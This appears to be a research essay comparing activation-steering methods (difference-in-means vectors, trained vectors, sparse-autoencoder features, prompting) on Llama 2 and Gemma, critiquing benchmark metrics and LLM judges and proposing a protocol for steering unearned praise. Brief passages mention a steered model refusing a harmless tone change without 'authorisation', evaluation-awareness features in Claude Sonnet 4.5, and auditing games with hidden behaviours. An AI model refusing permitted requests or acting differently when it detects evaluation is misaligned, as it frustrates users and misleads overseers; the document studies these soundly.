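In one example using Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B, the model with the corrigibility vector added agreed to speak more formally when it could choose between lettered answers. Asked the same question without the letters, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is a single example, and the average ratings of open-ended corrigibility did rise in the original experiments, but it shows that success in one format does not guarantee success in the other.

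In a second example, the model was steered to prefer a small reward now. Its answer was an apparent failure, since it wrote that it would wait a year for a better car. But at the decisive word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. Either several samples per instruction or the probabilities themselves would show how close the choice was.

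Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of ready-made continuations, reporting those that showed the behaviour separately from those that opposed it. They focused mainly on cases where the unsteered model leaned least towards the behaviour. On the hardest quarter of cases, the vector for immediate rewards lowered the likelihood of the opposing texts by 0.05 but also lowered that of the matching texts by 0.02. A measure of only the gap between them would record a gain of 0.03, even though the vector made the wanted text less likely. Inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, did better on truthfulness, raising the likelihood of truthful texts by 0.08 and lowering that of false ones by the same amount. GPT-4 wrote all the continuations, so they may differ from what Llama 2 would write, and the method works best alongside ratings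 of real replies.

Win rates can also mislead. Wu and colleagues counted a tie as half a win. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the supervised vector averaged 0.001, so it scored zero on practically every concept, yet its win rate against the features was 32%. Nearly all of that 32% must come from ties at zero, which means the features also scored zero on about 64% of the concepts, with no fully acceptable reply among the five tested for each. The average score and the share of concepts with any success would together be more informative than the win rate.

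### Comparing at equal effect

If each method is tested at only one strength, the comparison mostly reflects which strengths the researchers picked. The invented figures below show the concept rating, from 0 to 2, and the loss in mathematics accuracy, in percentage points.

| Strength | Vector: rating | Vector: loss | Feature: rating | Feature: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
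| Medium | 1.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 |
| High | 1.6 | 24 | 1.0 | 12 |

The feature does less damage than the vector in every row, but it also has less effect, so comparing them row by row doesn't show which is more targeted. At an equal rating of 0.6, the feature does 2 points of damage and the vector does 4. At 1.0, the feature does 12 and the vector about 8, interpolating between its first two rows. Only the vector has results above 1.0. The feature is therefore better for weak steering and the vector for strong steering, which no single pair of numbers could have shown.

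Wu and colleagues plotted such curves of concept rating against instruction rating. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at every level of the instruction rating. This is better evidence for ReFT-r1 than its average score, because the result does not depend on the choice of strength. However, the instruction rating measures only a small part of what steering can damage.

### What the side-effect benchmarks found

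Yang and colleagues widened the range of damage that a curve can show. They tested fluency, relevance to the instruction, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, strict instruction following, jailbreaks and refusals, social bias, and truthfulness. For each measure they computed

side effect = (score of the unsteered model) − (score of the steered model)

after turning every measure so that higher is better. The expensive tests covered only 50 of the 500 concepts.

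On both Gemma models, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without larger side effects overall. The highest-rated methods also had side effects. One that applies a trained vector at all layers, with a strength that varies by token, raised the concept rating on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12. Trained directions generally gave better trade-offs than those that need no training, such as difference in means.

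An overall figure like 0.12 depends on the weight given to each measure. If ten measures count equally, an average loss of 0.05 could mean a loss of 0.05 on each, or a loss of 0.5 on mathematics and none on the others. The difference matters to a user who needs the mathematics, so a comparison should show the separate curves next to the overall figure.

The damage also depends on the language of the prompts. When Yang and colleagues used prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the methods often conveyed the concept as well as they did in English, but relevance and fluency fell more. Testing only in English can therefore understate the damage.

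Other benchmarks measure how steering one behaviour affects others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) covers nine areas of safety and reports that steering in one routinely changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the other 66 in three models, which gives 4,422 possible side effects per model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 220 of these would look significant by chance alone, so the study corrects for the number of tests.

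The study's most useful result for comparing vectors with features is that the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the side effects. This gives little support to the expectation that a decoder direction at nearly right angles to the others will be safer, which comes from the popular explanation that overlap between directions causes side effects. The study also reports that other information can be used to predict which side effects will be large and which way they will go, which would help researchers decide what to test first.

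### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers trained these models to follow prompts, so a prompt is a hard baseline to match. This is a good reason to leave prompting out of the scientist's comparison. If a prompt beats both a feature and a difference in means, we learn nothing about which of the two directions represents the concept better.

The objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a chatbot to mention baseball and doesn't care why prompting works. A method that needs access to the model's activations should have to outperform prompting, which needs only a sentence of text. If anything, the published comparisons have put prompting at a disadvantage, since nobody searched for a good prompt.

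A fair test would include the weaknesses of prompts. Users can override a prompt more easily than a vector, as the attacks on Gemma 3 showed. Prompts also have no built-in strength setting. Yang and colleagues note that adjustable strength lets steering reach stronger effects than a prompt does, even if the drawbacks are large. Researchers could roughly vary a prompt's strength by writing a series of instructions, from "mention this if it fits" to "bring this up in every sentence", and plotting each as a point on the curve.

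### How far to trust the judge

If mistakes like those the judge made with the "cavalry" and "Spain" features are equally common for all methods, they only add noise. If they are more common for one method, as they may be for feature-level interventions, they can change the ranking. For example, if two methods' replies both deserve an average score of 1.0, but the judge wrongly gives zero to 10% of one method's replies and 30% of the other's, the methods will average about 0.9 and 0.7.

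Another source of bias in AxBench is that GPT-4o mini both wrote the positive examples and judged the replies. A vector trained on those examples therefore learned the judge's version of each concept, an advantage that features did not have. Yang and colleagues reduced this bias by using different models to write the examples and to judge the replies.

The judge's instructions also affect the scores. The instructions that Arad and colleagues print, following AxBench, tell the judge to rate relevance by topic alone, regardless of the reply's coherence or informativeness, so a reply that miscalculates a restaurant tip can get full marks for relevance. This helps explain how some of the highest-scoring vectors on AxBench could nearly eliminate a model's ability to do mathematics. Wu and colleagues also ran their judge at a temperature of 1, so it could rate the same reply differently on different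 runs.

A judge is still usable if people check it by rating a sample of replies from every method without knowing which method produced each one. With 100 replies per method, an error rate near 20% has a standard error of four percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 30%, but not 18% from 22%.

### When discovery without labels deserves credit

Features can save the work of labelling examples, but on AxBench the saving is tiny. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so all 144 for a concept cost less than a cent. Labels are similarly cheap for any concept that someone can name and a language model can write about.

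Features chosen using labels, such as those that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to forum tags, should be compared with vectors built from the same posts.

A fair comparison should credit features for helping to find behaviours that nobody knew to look for. For example, the rising activity of evaluation-related features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave auditors a reason to investigate. Steering scores do not measure this advantage. A better test would be to hide a behaviour in a model, give one team a dictionary of features and another only ordinary tools, and record how long each takes to find it. Once a team has named the behaviour, anyone can build contrast data for it and test whether the feature or a difference in means controls it better. The method that finds the behaviour faster could easily be worse at steering it.

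### A protocol for one concept

The procedure below compares the methods on unearned praise, meaning replies that compliment the user or their work without a reason. The numbers are suggestions, but researchers should settle on theirs before seeing any results.

1. Write down the definition, and choose two levels of effect at which to compare the methods, such as average ratings of 0.8 and 1.2 out of 2. Choosing these levels after seeing the curves would be another hidden search.
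2. Pick one instruction-tuned model with sparse autoencoders for three of its layers, trained on that same version of the model.
3. Have one language model write 72 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same instruction at about the same length, and only one contains unearned praise. Set aside 40 other instructions for making choices and 200 for the final test.
4. Enter a difference in means, a trained vector, a feature and a prompt. Enter the feature twice, chosen once from its description alone and once with the help of the pairs.
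5. Use the same operation for every direction, h′ = h + c·n·v̂. Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, n is the average activation length at the layer, and c is the strength. Apply it to the same tokens each time. Clamping can be an extra entry, with the reconstruction error restored.
6. Give every entry 1,200 replies for its search, divided as in the table below, and list any search that needs no replies, such as output scores, next to them.
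7. Freeze the winner of each search. Run it at eight strengths on the 200 test instructions, and use eight wordings of increasing insistence for the prompt. At each strength, also test mathematics, knowledge, fluency, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests.
8. Run the controls described after the table.
9. Have a model that did not write the pairs judge the replies without seeing which method produced them. Have people check 100 replies per method in the same way.
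10. Read each side effect off the curves at the two chosen levels. To get an interval for the difference between two methods, redraw the test instructions at random many times and recompute it. Report any method that never reaches a level, and the share of instructions on which steering reduced the praise.
11. Rebuild the difference in means and the trained vector from several random halves of the pairs, to see how much the result depends on the examples.

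| Entry | What the 1,200 replies try |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 3 layers × 10 strengths × 40 instructions |
| Trained vector | 6 training settings × 5 strengths × 40 instructions |
| Feature | 12 candidates × 5 strengths × 20 instructions |
| Prompt | 30 prompts × 40 instructions |

The comparison needs three groups of 20 control directions, all the same length as the real ones. The first group contains random directions, which show what a push of that size does by itself. The second comes from shuffling the labels on the examples and computing a difference in means, as Yang and colleagues did for their control. These vectors follow the ways activations actually vary, so they may disturb the model more than random directions do. The third group contains random features that are active about as often as the chosen one. If the real direction were no better than the 20 in a group, it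 would have only a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all.

Another control, for the search itself, is to put 12 random features through the same selection as the 12 real candidates and score the winner on the test instructions. If the random winner does nearly as well as the chosen feature, trying a dozen features mattered more than knowing what any of them meant.

With 200 test replies per method and a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two average ratings has a standard error of about 0.08, or somewhat less if both methods do poorly on the same instructions. A test on one concept can therefore detect a large difference, but not one of 0.07, which would need more than 900 replies per method to reach two standard errors. Those extra replies would be better used to test more concepts, chosen from a list fixed in advance, because a vector that works well for praise may fail for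 refusal.
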